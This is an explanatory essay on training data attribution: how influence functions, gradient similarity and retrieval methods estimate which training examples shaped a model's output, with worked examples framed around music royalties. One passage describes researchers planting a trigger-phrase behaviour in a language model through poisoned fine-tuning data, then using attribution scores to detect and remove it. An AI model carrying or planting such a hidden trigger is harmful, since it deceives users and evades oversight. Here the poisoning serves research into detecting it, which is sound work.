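For the singer who wants to know why a clip sounds like her, B might be the model's loss on the clip, P might be removing her catalogue from the training data, and T might be retraining from scratch. The table shows the specifications that Li and colleagues assign to the main types of method.

| Method | Behaviour B | Intervention P | Training process T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear model on the query | Add an auxiliary loss for the example | One training step |
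| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One training step |
| Following the training run, as TracIn does | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects combined over the run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimising near the trained parameters |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Remove the example | Retraining |

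Loss on the query is only the usual choice for the gradient-based methods, which work with any behaviour that has a gradient.

To derive the common formula, one splits each gradient into a part that concerns the model's outputs and a part that concerns its parameters. Let f(x) be the model's outputs on input x, such as one number for each possible next word. Let J_x, the Jacobian, be the table that gives the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. By the chain rule,

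∇ℓ(z) = J_xᵀ s_ℓ(z) and ∇B(q) = J_qᵀ s_B(q)

Here x is the input in the training example z. The training signal s_ℓ(z) is the rate at which the example's loss changes as the model's outputs on x change. The behaviour signal s_B(q) is the rate at which the behaviour changes as the model's outputs on the query q change.

Now raise the weight of example z by a small amount α. If the parameters respond in proportion to the example's gradient, they start to move at the rate

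dθ/dα = −R ∇ℓ(z)

where R is a matrix that depends on the training process. Taking the inner product with the behaviour's gradient gives

score(z) = −s_B(q)ᵀ J_q R J_xᵀ s_ℓ(z)

Read from right to left, the formula describes a chain of effects. The example's loss pushes the model's outputs on that example in some direction (s_ℓ), and J_xᵀ translates this into a push on the parameters. R determines how far the parameters move in response. J_q converts their movement into a change in the outputs on the query, and s_B converts that change in outputs into a change in the behaviour. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

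The familiar methods differ mainly in R. A single training step of size η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), so R is η times the identity matrix and the formula becomes gradient similarity. TracIn adds up one such term for each checkpoint. If the model instead reaches a new minimum, the response is −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), as in the derivation of the influence function, and R is the inverse Hessian. Damping replaces H⁻¹ with (H + λI)⁻¹, which approaches I/λ as λ grows, so it produces intermediate cases. Wei and colleagues suggest using λ to move between the two kinds of method.

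Feature similarity results from keeping R = ηI and dropping both signals. Li and colleagues show this with a linear model whose output is wᵀφ(x), where the features φ stay fixed and only the weights w change. They give training example x an auxiliary loss of −wᵀφ(x), which falls as the model's output on x rises, whatever the example's real target may be. One training step then changes w to w + ηφ(x), so the output on the query changes by

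η φ(q)ᵀ φ(x)

Apart from the constant η, this is the retrieval score. In the common formula, the behaviour signal is always 1 and the training signal is always −1, as if every training example pushed its own output up with the same force.

With hidden states, it is easy to see what gets lost. A language model multiplies its final hidden state h by a matrix of weights to produce its outputs. If only those weights can change, the common formula for a single predicted word and a single training step is

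score(z) = −η (s_Bᵀ s_ℓ)(h_qᵀ h_z)

Retrieval by hidden state keeps the right-hand factor, which measures similarity, but drops the left-hand factor, which determines whether the example raised or lowered the behaviour.

Suppose an image classifier gives a training photo a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and the behaviour is the model's raw output for "cat" on a similar photo. With the standard classification loss, −s_Bᵀs_ℓ is 0.4 if the training photo is labelled "cat" and −0.6 if it is labelled "dog". The similarity is the same in both cases. Bacha and George (2025) describe the same effect in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. An image from another class that the model treats as similar to the test image gets a negative score because it works against the prediction. Li and colleagues also found that adding both signals back to hidden-state similarity raised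 its score for finding corrupted answers in a language model's training data from 0.100, about chance level, to 0.984 out of 1.

Gradient-based methods and retrieval are similar in practice as well as mathematically, because a store of compressed gradients works like a search engine. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) multiply each compressed gradient by the inverse square root of an approximate Hessian before storing it. They do the same to the query's gradient, so the inner product of the two vectors contains the full inverse Hessian. Answering a query then means finding the stored vectors that best match the query's vector, as with embeddings. Unlike an embedding, a gradient records how the model would have to change to fit an example, including its target.

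### A worked example

We can calculate every score by hand for a model with two parameters. Suppose the model predicts how energetic listeners will find a song, based on the amounts of drums (x₁) and brass (x₂). Its prediction is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training minimises half the squared error, summed over four songs.

| Song | Features (drums, brass) | Target | Prediction after training | Prediction minus target |
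|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Only A and B have drums, so they determine w₁. Their gradients sum to zero when 2(2w₁ − 5) + w₁ = 0, which gives w₁ = 2. C and D have identical features but targets of 0 and 2, so w₂ is the mean of those targets, 1. The query is a new song with features (1, 1), and the behaviour is the model's prediction for it, which is 3.

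In this model, each Jacobian is the song's list of features. The behaviour signal is 1 because the behaviour is the output, and the training signal is the prediction minus the target. The Hessian has a curvature of 2² + 1² = 5 for w₁ and 1² + 1² = 2 for w₂, with zeros elsewhere. Its inverse therefore multiplies pulls on w₁ by 0.2 and pulls on w₂ by 0.5.

With η = 1, song A's feature similarity to the query is 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. Gradient similarity multiplies this by the training signal of −1 and reverses the sign, which gives 2 again. The influence function also multiplies by 0.2, which gives 0.4. If the model trains without A, only B determines w₁, so w₁ falls to 0 and the prediction falls from 3 to 1. The exact score is therefore 2. The same calculations for all four songs give the following scores.

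| Song | Feature similarity | Gradient similarity | Influence function | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Feature similarity gives B, C and D equal credit, although B and C lower the prediction and D raises it. C and D have identical features, so comparing features cannot distinguish them, yet removing C raises the prediction to 4 and removing D lowers it to 2. A scheme that paid by similarity would pay the owners of B and C for a prediction that their songs lowered.

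Gradient similarity gets all four signs right but wrongly ranks B as the strongest opponent. B has a large error, but A keeps w₁ from moving much, which gradient similarity doesn't account for. The influence function does, and it correctly ranks C as a stronger opponent than B. However, it ranks D above A, although removing A changes the prediction twice as much as removing D.

The leverage correction fixes this last mistake. A song's leverage is xᵀH⁻¹x, which is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C and D. Dividing each influence score by one minus the leverage gives the exact removal scores: 0.4/0.2 = 2 for A, −0.4/0.8 = −0.5 for B, −0.5/0.5 = −1 for C and 0.5/0.5 = 1 for D. A's score needs the largest correction because A has the highest leverage.

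Many large-scale systems, including the one that Chang and colleagues built, also divide each gradient by its length, so that examples with unusually large gradients don't rank first for every query. Doing this to gradient similarity here would give A and D a score of 0.71, and B and C a score of −0.71. It would keep the signs but remove the differences in size, so normalised scores are better suited to drawing up a list of examples than to dividing money.

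Bacha and George use a similar two-feature model to divide a prediction exactly among the training examples. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, so each example's share is its weight times its target. Without the penalty term that they include, the shares here would be 0.4 × 5 = 2 for A, 0.5 × 2 = 1 for D, and zero for B and C, which add up to the prediction of 3. A share is the amount by which the prediction would fall if the song's target were set to zero and the model retrained. B and C already have targets of zero, so their shares are zero even though their removal scores are −0.5 and −1. Both kinds of score are exact, but they measure the effects of different changes to the data, so an owner who asks for an "exact" contribution still has to choose which change to measure.

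### How far the unification goes

The training step that turns feature similarity into an exact influence is hypothetical. Li and colleagues constructed it afterwards to interpret a score that others had proposed for different reasons. The same construction would work for any features, even irrelevant ones. If φ listed the digits of each song's catalogue number, the inner product of two such lists would still be an exact influence on a linear model that used those digits as features. So being able to construct such a step does not show that a similarity score is informative about the music generator.

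The interpretation is most convincing for hidden states from the model's own final layer, because the model's real outputs are a linear function of them. With a separate embedding model, the linear model in the derivation is only hypothetical.

The formula is also local, meaning that it uses the model's response at the start of a change to estimate the effect of the whole change. Li and colleagues also give an exact version, which adds up the response along the path from the actual model to the altered one. The two can give very different results, as they do for song A. If A has weight a in the training loss, then w₁ = 10a/(4a + 1), and w₁ grows with a at a rate of 10/(4a + 1)². At full weight the rate is 0.4, which is the influence score. It is 1.1 at half weight and approaches 10 as the weight approaches zero. The average over the whole path is 2, the effect of removing the song. No choice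 of R can make up for this in general, because R describes only the starting point.

BM25 fits the scheme poorly because it treats the query and the document differently, whereas Li and colleagues' derivation applies the same features to both. BM25 multiplies a factor from the query by a factor from the document for each word and adds up the results, but only the document's factor depends on word counts and length. To compare 12 methods as inner products, Schoenegger and Roth represented each document by the list of its BM25 scores against the training documents. Two documents then match if their wording resembles the same training documents, even if they share few words with each other. That is a reasonable measure of similarity, but it is no longer BM25 as search engines use it. OLMoTrace is even further from the formula, because it gives no credit to a document without an exact match.

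Groups of examples cause a different problem. The common formula scores each example separately, so the natural score for a catalogue is the sum of its songs' scores. That sum is wrong when songs can substitute for one another. Feature similarity does not account for substitution at all. If the training set contained a second copy of song A, each copy would still score 2, because with a fixed encoder the score depends only on the query and the example.

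AirRep handles groups by replacing the sum with a weighted average, in which examples more strongly related to the query get larger weights. If φᵢ is the embedding of example i, the score of group S is

score(S) = Σ αᵢ φ(q)ᵀφᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to exp(|φ(q)ᵀφᵢ|) and the weights add up to 1

A group with one example of similarity 3 and nine of similarity 0 scores 2.07, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.3. Two identical examples together score the same as one alone, so duplication does not double the score as it would in a sum. Sun and colleagues relate these weights to the interaction terms that come from extending the influence function's approximation one step further. Because an example no longer has a fixed score of its own within a group, the rule departs from the common formula.

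Methods that share a formula can still give very different scores. Schoenegger and Roth compared their 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning datasets. They tested whether the difference between one method's scores for two random training documents could predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. Across families, only the pairing of word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. They also read the top matches for a sample of queries and found that BM25's matches were often due to repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradients and embeddings tended to find examples of the same type of task.

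In a test by Schoenegger and Roth, gradient similarity and its Hessian-corrected version predicted each other's choices well, yet their overall rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that two methods can agree on pairs while disagreeing on the full ranking, but a ranking is made up of pairs. A more likely explanation is that their test fitted a separate classifier to each query, and the classifier was free to reverse the order. The two methods could therefore agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others, which would leave the average correlation close to zero. If so, a user who replaced one method with the other would sometimes get a nearly reversed ranking.

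These differences matter when developers take the common shortcut of using a fast search to draw up a shortlist and computing gradients only for the examples on it. If the search leaves out an influential song because it shares no obvious features with the clip, the song never gets a gradient score. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing the search and scoring methods from the same family, although that gives up much of the saving in computation when the scoring method uses gradients.

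### Does similarity count as influence?

Liu and colleagues justify searching for overlapping text with the heuristic that such examples are "likely to be influential", but in the paper's limitations section they warn readers not to interpret the retrieved documents as having caused the output. Both statements can be true, because documents with overlapping text can be influential on average even if any given document on the list did not cause the output.

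Chang and colleagues tested the heuristic on factual questions, such as which country Carleton College is in. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters and searched for the training passages behind its answers, using BM25 and their own gradient-based method, TrackStar. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that influence the model. The researchers measured influence by taking one more training step on each retrieved passage and checking how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Many of the influential passages did not state the fact, and some merely contained common names or other facts of the same kind.

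The second test, however, favours gradients, because one more training step is almost exactly the counterfactual that gradient similarity approximates. It does not show which passages would have left the model worse off if they had been absent from the start. The two kinds of result were also closer in larger models and in models with more training, so the gap may be smaller in today's systems. Still, the experiment shows that the distinction between corroborative and contributive sources makes a measurable difference in practice.

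Others don't think retrieval needs to measure influence. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs designed to make its outputs easier to explain. For any passage the model writes, a user can retrieve the training examples whose representations are closest to it. The researchers claim only that the model represents these examples similarly to its output. They say that a claim about influence would require estimating what retraining would do. They consider the result meaningful only if the similarity comes from the representation that the model itself uses for prediction, which rules out BM25 and separate embedding models.

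This position is sound and compatible with the mathematics of Li and colleagues, whose formula shows exactly what the similarity leaves out. The claim is modest enough to check, and it is useful to someone who wants to find related training data or spot a copy. But Madsen and colleagues still call the result training data attribution, as do many who sell or build retrieval tools, and a songwriter who sees her song on a list of attributions will naturally conclude that it helped to produce the clip. In the worked example, song C would appear on that list with the same score as D, even though C lowered the model's prediction.

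A similarity score can be interpreted as a measure of influence if tests show that it predicts the effects of actual changes to the training data. AirRep's score for a single example is an inner product of two embeddings, as in ordinary retrieval, and its formula contains no gradient of the language model. Yet it predicted the results of fine-tuning better than the gradient-based methods in the same test, so there is more reason to treat it as a measure of influence in that setting.

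## Why do attribution methods disagree with one another?

In the four-song model of musical energy, gradient similarity gave song B a score of −2, and the influence function gave it −0.4. Li and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of such a disagreement. One is specification mismatch, where the methods estimate different quantities because they differ in the behaviour, the change to the data or the training process they consider. The other is approximation error, the gap between a method's score and the exact quantity under its own specification, and only this second cause is a mistake.

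The gap between two methods' scores is the sum of three parts:

score₁ − score₂ = (score₁ − exact₁) + (exact₁ − exact₂) + (exact₂ − score₂)

Two attribution methods can disagree because each has its own approximation error and because they estimate different quantities, which is called specification mismatch. The energy model is simple enough to calculate all three parts of the disagreement. Suppose that someone uses the influence function to estimate the effect of removing a song and retraining. Gradient similarity instead estimates the effect of one more training step, and its estimate is exact here because the prediction is a linear function of the parameters.

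| Song | Gradient similarity minus influence function | Specification mismatch | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 |
| B | −2 − (−0.4) = −1.6 | −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 | −0.5 − (−0.4) = −0.1 |

The methods differ by 1.6 on both songs. For song A, the whole gap comes from the influence function's error, while for song B nearly all of it comes from mismatch. Telling these causes apart requires the exact values, which nobody has for a large model.

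Li and colleagues point out that even when two methods share a specification, a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is inaccurate. Two methods can also agree when both are inaccurate. For example, the influence function and gradient similarity both give the tempo model's only waltz a score of zero, although the model depends on it.

Whether a gap counts as an error also depends on the chosen target. Song A's influence score of 0.4 is far too low as an estimate of the effect of removing the song, but exactly right as the response to a slight change in its weight. Bae and colleagues made the same distinction in 2022. They used "gap" for the effects of the fresh start, the damping and the unfinished training, and "error" for the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse. The distinction is useful, but developers could also use it as an excuse. A developer who tells a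 record label that the scores estimate the effect of removal can't switch to a different target when retraining gives a different result.

### Exact rankings under different specifications

Li and colleagues tested how much the specification matters on its own by using a model whose exact effects they could calculate. They trained a logistic regression model, whose loss has a single minimum, on 20,000 small clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each of 1,000 query images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.408 therefore means the rankings agree on about 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means they agree on half, as random rankings would.

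They then changed one part of the specification at a time.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a very small increase in weight | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removal and a large increase in weight | 0.771 |
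| Training process | One training step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 |

The logit is the model's raw output for the correct class, before the model converts its outputs into probabilities. The hard margin is the logit minus the highest output for any other class, and the soft margin takes all the other classes into account. Loss and logit can rank training images differently. If the correct class is "coat", a training image that lowers the output for "shirt" makes "coat" more probable, which reduces the loss without changing the logit. Loss and soft margin always give the same ranking, because the soft margin rises whenever the loss falls.

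The change to the data affected the ranking less. The large increase added 0.1 times the example's loss to the training loss. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, this is like adding 2,000 copies of one image, so the small change in the ranking is surprising.

The training process made the largest difference. The inverse-Hessian response, on which influence functions rely, agreed with the effect of a single training step on only 52% of pairs, and the two had the same sign for only 52% of the training images. A song that supported an output under one specification would therefore have about an even chance of opposing it under the other. The researchers used some damping, so the inverse-Hessian response was not exact. But damping usually brings the two kinds of score closer together, so it is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

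Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small neural network on CIFAR-10 and got similar results for the behaviour and the training process. However, removal and added weight now gave unrelated rankings, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06, and their signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of the images. Unrelated scores would normally agree in sign about half the time. The signs probably disagreed so often because both calculations continued training a network that had not converged. The extra training would change the behaviour in the same direction in both cases, and the scores would then have opposite signs because the removal score is the removal effect with its sign reversed. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the effect of further training on the full data. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence that removal and added weight differ so much.

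### Errors under a fixed specification

Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and compared the gradient formula with the actual result of one training step, using step sizes from 0.01 to 1. With larger steps, the estimated rankings for the loss and the hard margin became less accurate, but the ranking for the logit stayed accurate because the logit is a linear function of their model's parameters. The inverse-Hessian score also became less accurate as the change in weight grew.

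Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured errors in larger models. They tested how well unrolling formulas estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one training step and then completing the run as before. The usual formulas assume that each step follows the gradient alone, but most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size and carries information over from earlier steps. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with retraining. For the language model GPT-2, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.372 with the usual formula and 0.734 with the AdamW formula.

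Deng and colleagues call the optimiser mismatch an error because they chose the actual AdamW run as their target. In Li and colleagues' terms, the older formula could also be described as estimating the effect on a different training run that never took place. Either way, two methods may disagree simply because one of them assumes an optimiser that wasn't used in training.

The error that remained was larger when the learning rate was higher or when more training was still to come. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the AdamW formula's scores had a rank correlation of 0.665 with the true effects at the lowest learning rate, but only 0.276 at the highest. The researchers also derived a way to estimate the size of each example's error without retraining, and these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual sizes. A data owner would benefit from seeing such an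 estimate beside each score, but only the developer has the training records to compute it.

### How the choice of behaviour changes which method looks best

The exact effects of training examples are impractical to compute for large networks, so Li and colleagues planted faulty examples and checked whether they could be found using the scores. In one test, they mislabelled about a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained an image classifier on the whole set. They then ranked the training images by their estimated harm to the model's predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled images.

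They judged each ranking by its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At any point down a ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of all mislabelled images found so far. The AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each mislabelled image. For example, if the first and fourth images in a list of five are mislabelled, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, which averages 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of mislabelled images in the data, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains, so chance here is about 0.2.

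| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

The influence function did much better than TracIn when the behaviour being attributed was the loss, but much worse when it was the logit. Many benchmarks test only the loss, so the method they rank highest may not be the best for another behaviour.

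The choice between the logit and the loss also affected how useful the rankings were. For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 4,500 images and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the logit, but by only 1.1 points when it used the loss. Removing 4,500 random images lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

Li and colleagues also planted a behaviour in Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in one context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the phrase in a different context and the right answer, so an attribution method could not succeed just by looking for the phrase. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of test questions that had the phrase in the first context.

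TracIn found the 500 harmful examples with an AUPRC of 0.481 when the behaviour was the loss on the whole response, and 0.872 when it was the logit of the answer letter. A random ranking scores about 0.1. Most of each response was explanation that the researchers had left unchanged, so averaging the loss over the response diluted the effect of one wrong letter. The researchers then removed the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest with the answer logit and retrained the model. The planted behaviour fell to about 5%, almost the same as when they removed all 500 harmful examples. When they used the loss on the whole response to choose which examples to remove, it fell only to 56% on average, and the results varied widely between runs.

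The answer logit was not always the best choice. In a separate test, the researchers replaced some explanations with unrelated ones but kept the right answers. Gradient similarity found these examples with an AUPRC of 0.596 when the behaviour was the loss on the explanation, but 0.242 when it was the margin between the stated answer and its strongest rival. When they repeated the planted-behaviour test on Llama-3.1-8B, plain similarity of hidden states had a higher average AUPRC than any gradient method, though its results varied widely between runs.

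These tests measure whether a method finds harmful examples, which it can do without correctly estimating the size of each example's effect. The researchers could tell which behaviour worked best only because they had planted the examples. A singer who wants to know why a clip sounds like her has no known examples to check the results against, so she has to choose a behaviour that fits her question.

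One way to do this is to compare two queries that differ only in the property of interest. Sindlinger and colleagues studied grammar with pairs such as "There are few cars" and the ungrammatical "There are all cars". For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on the ungrammatical version from its influence on the grammatical one, which cancelled most of the influence on the shared words. The singer would need two clips identical except for the voice, which might be hard to produce.

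### Which methods agree with one another

Schoenegger and Roth compared attribution methods directly with one another, without using retraining as a reference. They divided the methods into four families, or paradigms, according to the information used: gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, or word overlap. For each of their 35 fine-tuned models, they scored 1,000 random training documents and measured agreement in three ways:

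- Representational alignment measures whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another. Each method represents a document as a list of numbers. After subtracting the average list, one calculates the inner product of every pair of documents. The main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two resulting tables and equals 1 if they are proportional.
- Functional alignment is the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for the same query, averaged over queries.
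- Cross-method predictability is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher.

Methods in the same family had similar representations but agreed only moderately in their scores. Methods from different families had low agreement on all three measures, with few exceptions. This pattern hardly changed from one base model to another. Random errors would not produce such a stable pattern, so the families probably measure different things, although systematic error could also explain it.

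The clustering also means that agreement between similar methods should count for less. If three gradient methods all credit the same song, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the methods share weaknesses, such as giving little credit to training examples that the model fits perfectly.

Gradient similarity and its Hessian-corrected version also had similar representations, which makes the near-zero correlation between their scores even more surprising. A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The Hessian correction then divides the first entry of each gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The table shows the scores of three documents for two queries, with gradients (1, 1) and (0, 1).

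| Document | Gradient | Corrected gradient | Query (1, 1): plain, corrected | Query (0, 1): plain, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 6, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| Y | (4, 1) | (0.4, 1) | 5, 1.4 | 1, 1 |
| Z | (2, 2) | (0.2, 2) | 4, 2.2 | 2, 2 |

With or without the correction, the three documents lie evenly spaced on a straight line, with Y in the middle. The two tables of inner products are therefore proportional, and the CKA is 1. But the correction reverses the ranking for the first query and leaves it unchanged for the second, so the rank correlations are −1 and 1, which average to zero. Predictability is still perfect, because each query has its own classifier, and the one for the first query can learn that the order is reversed.

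CKA compares documents only with one another, so it can miss a change in how they relate to the query. Schoenegger and Roth argue that one method may still substitute for another when their rank correlation is low. That is true in principle, but their classifier learns from pairs that the more compute-intensive method has already ranked. Someone who had only the other method would not know for which queries to reverse its ranking.

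The near-zero correlation is still surprising because Schoenegger and Roth calculated the correction with DataInf's formula, and DataInf's scores were usually almost proportional to gradient similarity in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The amount of damping may explain the difference. The studies also used different measures. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, while rank correlation counts every document equally.

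### What this means for a price list

Even exact methods that rank data owners identically can divide money differently. Suppose that a music model gives the next note of a melody a probability of 0.9. Retraining without label X's catalogue lowers this probability to 0.8, and retraining without label Y's lowers it to 0.5. If the labels share a payment in proportion to these effects, X's share depends on the behaviour:

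| Behaviour | Effect of X | Effect of Y | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Logarithm of the probability (the usual loss with its sign reversed) | 0.12 | 0.59 | 17% |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 2.20 | 27% |

Y ranks above X under all three behaviours, so comparing rankings would reveal no disagreement. But X would earn about 60% more under log-odds than under the loss.

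The same problem arises when the behaviour being attributed is the whole model's performance. Data valuation then relies on a utility function, which scores how useful any subset of the data is (*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, 2025). In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) show that small, reasonable changes to this function can substantially change the values of the data, even if the model stays the same.

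In one example, an analyst fits a regression with 100 features to 1,000 records and wants to divide the resulting profit among the records according to their Shapley values. This requires a value for every smaller group of records, but the regression has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The analyst could add a penalty term that makes the regression solvable, or could assign such small groups a value of zero. Both choices are defensible, and nothing about the model the company uses favors either one.

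Diehl and Wilson conclude that even a valuer acting in good faith has no principled way to justify one specification over another. This is a strong objection to presenting the values as objective, but a payment scheme is still possible. Buyers and sellers often agree on conventions that have reasonable alternatives, and they could agree on a specification too, preferably before anyone knows whom it favours.

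A price list based on attribution scores should therefore state which model behaviour the scores measure and on what scale, whether they estimate the effect of removing single songs or whole catalogues, and what training follows the removal. Competing methods can then estimate the same quantity, and retraining under the agreed specification can show which is more accurate. The parties could also calculate each owner's share under every specification they consider reasonable. If label X's share ranges from 17% to 27% across these specifications, the choice among them is a commercial term, and X should negotiate it as it would the royalty rate.

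## How well do attribution scores predict what retraining would show?

The best technical argument for relying on attribution scores is that researchers can test the predictions based on them by retraining the model. They can measure whether the model's loss on a clip rises when a song is left out of training, whereas people may disagree about whether the clip sounds like the song. How often the predictions are right depends on the method, the model and what the test measures.

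### How the tests work

The most direct test compares the scores with measured leave-one-out effects. *LoRIF* (2026) describes this test on the smallest version of GPT-2. The researchers picked 50 of 1,024 training passages at random before computing any scores, so the test wasn't limited to passages that a method had ranked highly. They then trained one model on all the passages and 50 others, each without one of the chosen passages. They did this with each of 50 random seeds (numbers that fix chance elements of training, such as the order of the data), which took 2,550 training runs.

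The more common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many examples at once:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, such as half the data.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, usually several times with different seeds, and average the behaviour on the query.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour.
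5. Average the result over many queries.

Large removals have effects that are easier to measure, and the same retrained models serve for every query.

The four-song model of musical energy is small enough for us to calculate an LDS by hand. The table shows the four pairs that contain one song with drums (A or B) and one with brass (C or D). The other two pairs would each leave one of the model's parameters without data.

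| Songs kept | Prediction after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of gradient similarities | Sum of feature similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| A and D | 4.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.9 | −3 | 2 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 2 |

The rank correlation with retraining is 0.8 for the influence function, 1 for gradient similarity and 0.89 for feature similarity. Feature similarity has a higher correlation than the influence function even though it gives positive scores to B and C, two songs that lower the prediction. The LDS doesn't penalise this because all the subsets are the same size, so adding the same number to every song's score raises every subset's total equally and doesn't change their ranking. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it either. A method can therefore have a perfect LDS even if many of its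 scores have the wrong sign and all of them are the wrong size.

### Training randomness

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much models trained on the same data differ. They divided the variance between random seeds by the variance between random halves of the training data. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned on pairs of questions and sentences. Changing the seed therefore had a larger effect on the image classifier than changing which half of the data it was trained on.

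The effect of a single example is much smaller than that of half the data. If the effects of single images add up, the variance between random halves of n images is about n/4 times the typical squared effect of one image. With 50,000 images and a ratio of 3.43, the standard deviation between seeds is about 200 times the typical effect. Measuring that effect with a standard error no larger than the effect itself would take more than 80,000 training runs with the image and as many without it. Some images matter far more than the typical one, and using the same seeds with and without the image, as *LoRIF* did with its passages, can cancel some of the noise. Still, for most examples in a large training set, a single retraining gives almost no information about the average effect.

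Noise also lowers the LDS. If λ is the ratio of the two variances and the tester retrains R times on each subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

When λ = 3.43, a perfect method would get an LDS of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five, a common choice. A low LDS can therefore mean that the tester retrained too few times. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset.

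The attribution scores are noisy too. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn vary considerably between training runs that differ only in how the data were shuffled. If a platform computed royalties from a single run, part of each payment would depend on chance.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but it means the usual LDS tests whether scores predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. A songwriter who asks about a clip wants to know about the model that produced it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call this problem single-model attribution. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produce the same model and any change in behaviour comes from the change in the data. They point out that averaging a perfect single-model method over many seeds would also predict the average model perfectly,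 but a method that predicts the average perfectly may not do so for a single model.

*f-INE* instead defines an example's influence as how easily one can tell the range of results with it from the range without it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach, distributional attribution, which treats training randomness as part of what it attributes. Single-model attribution suits a dispute over an existing output. The average better suits a licence that will cover several versions of a model, because it doesn't depend on one accidental ordering of the data.

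### MAGIC: accurate scores for one query at a time

MAGIC calculates exactly how the trained model responds to a small change in each example's weight. It starts with the gradient of the behaviour at the end of training and works backwards. At each training step, it calculates how the weights of the examples used in that step affected the behaviour, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. An example's influence score is the sum of these effects over all steps. The method is unrolling without SOURCE's approximations. To limit memory use, MAGIC stores only a few of the intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed.

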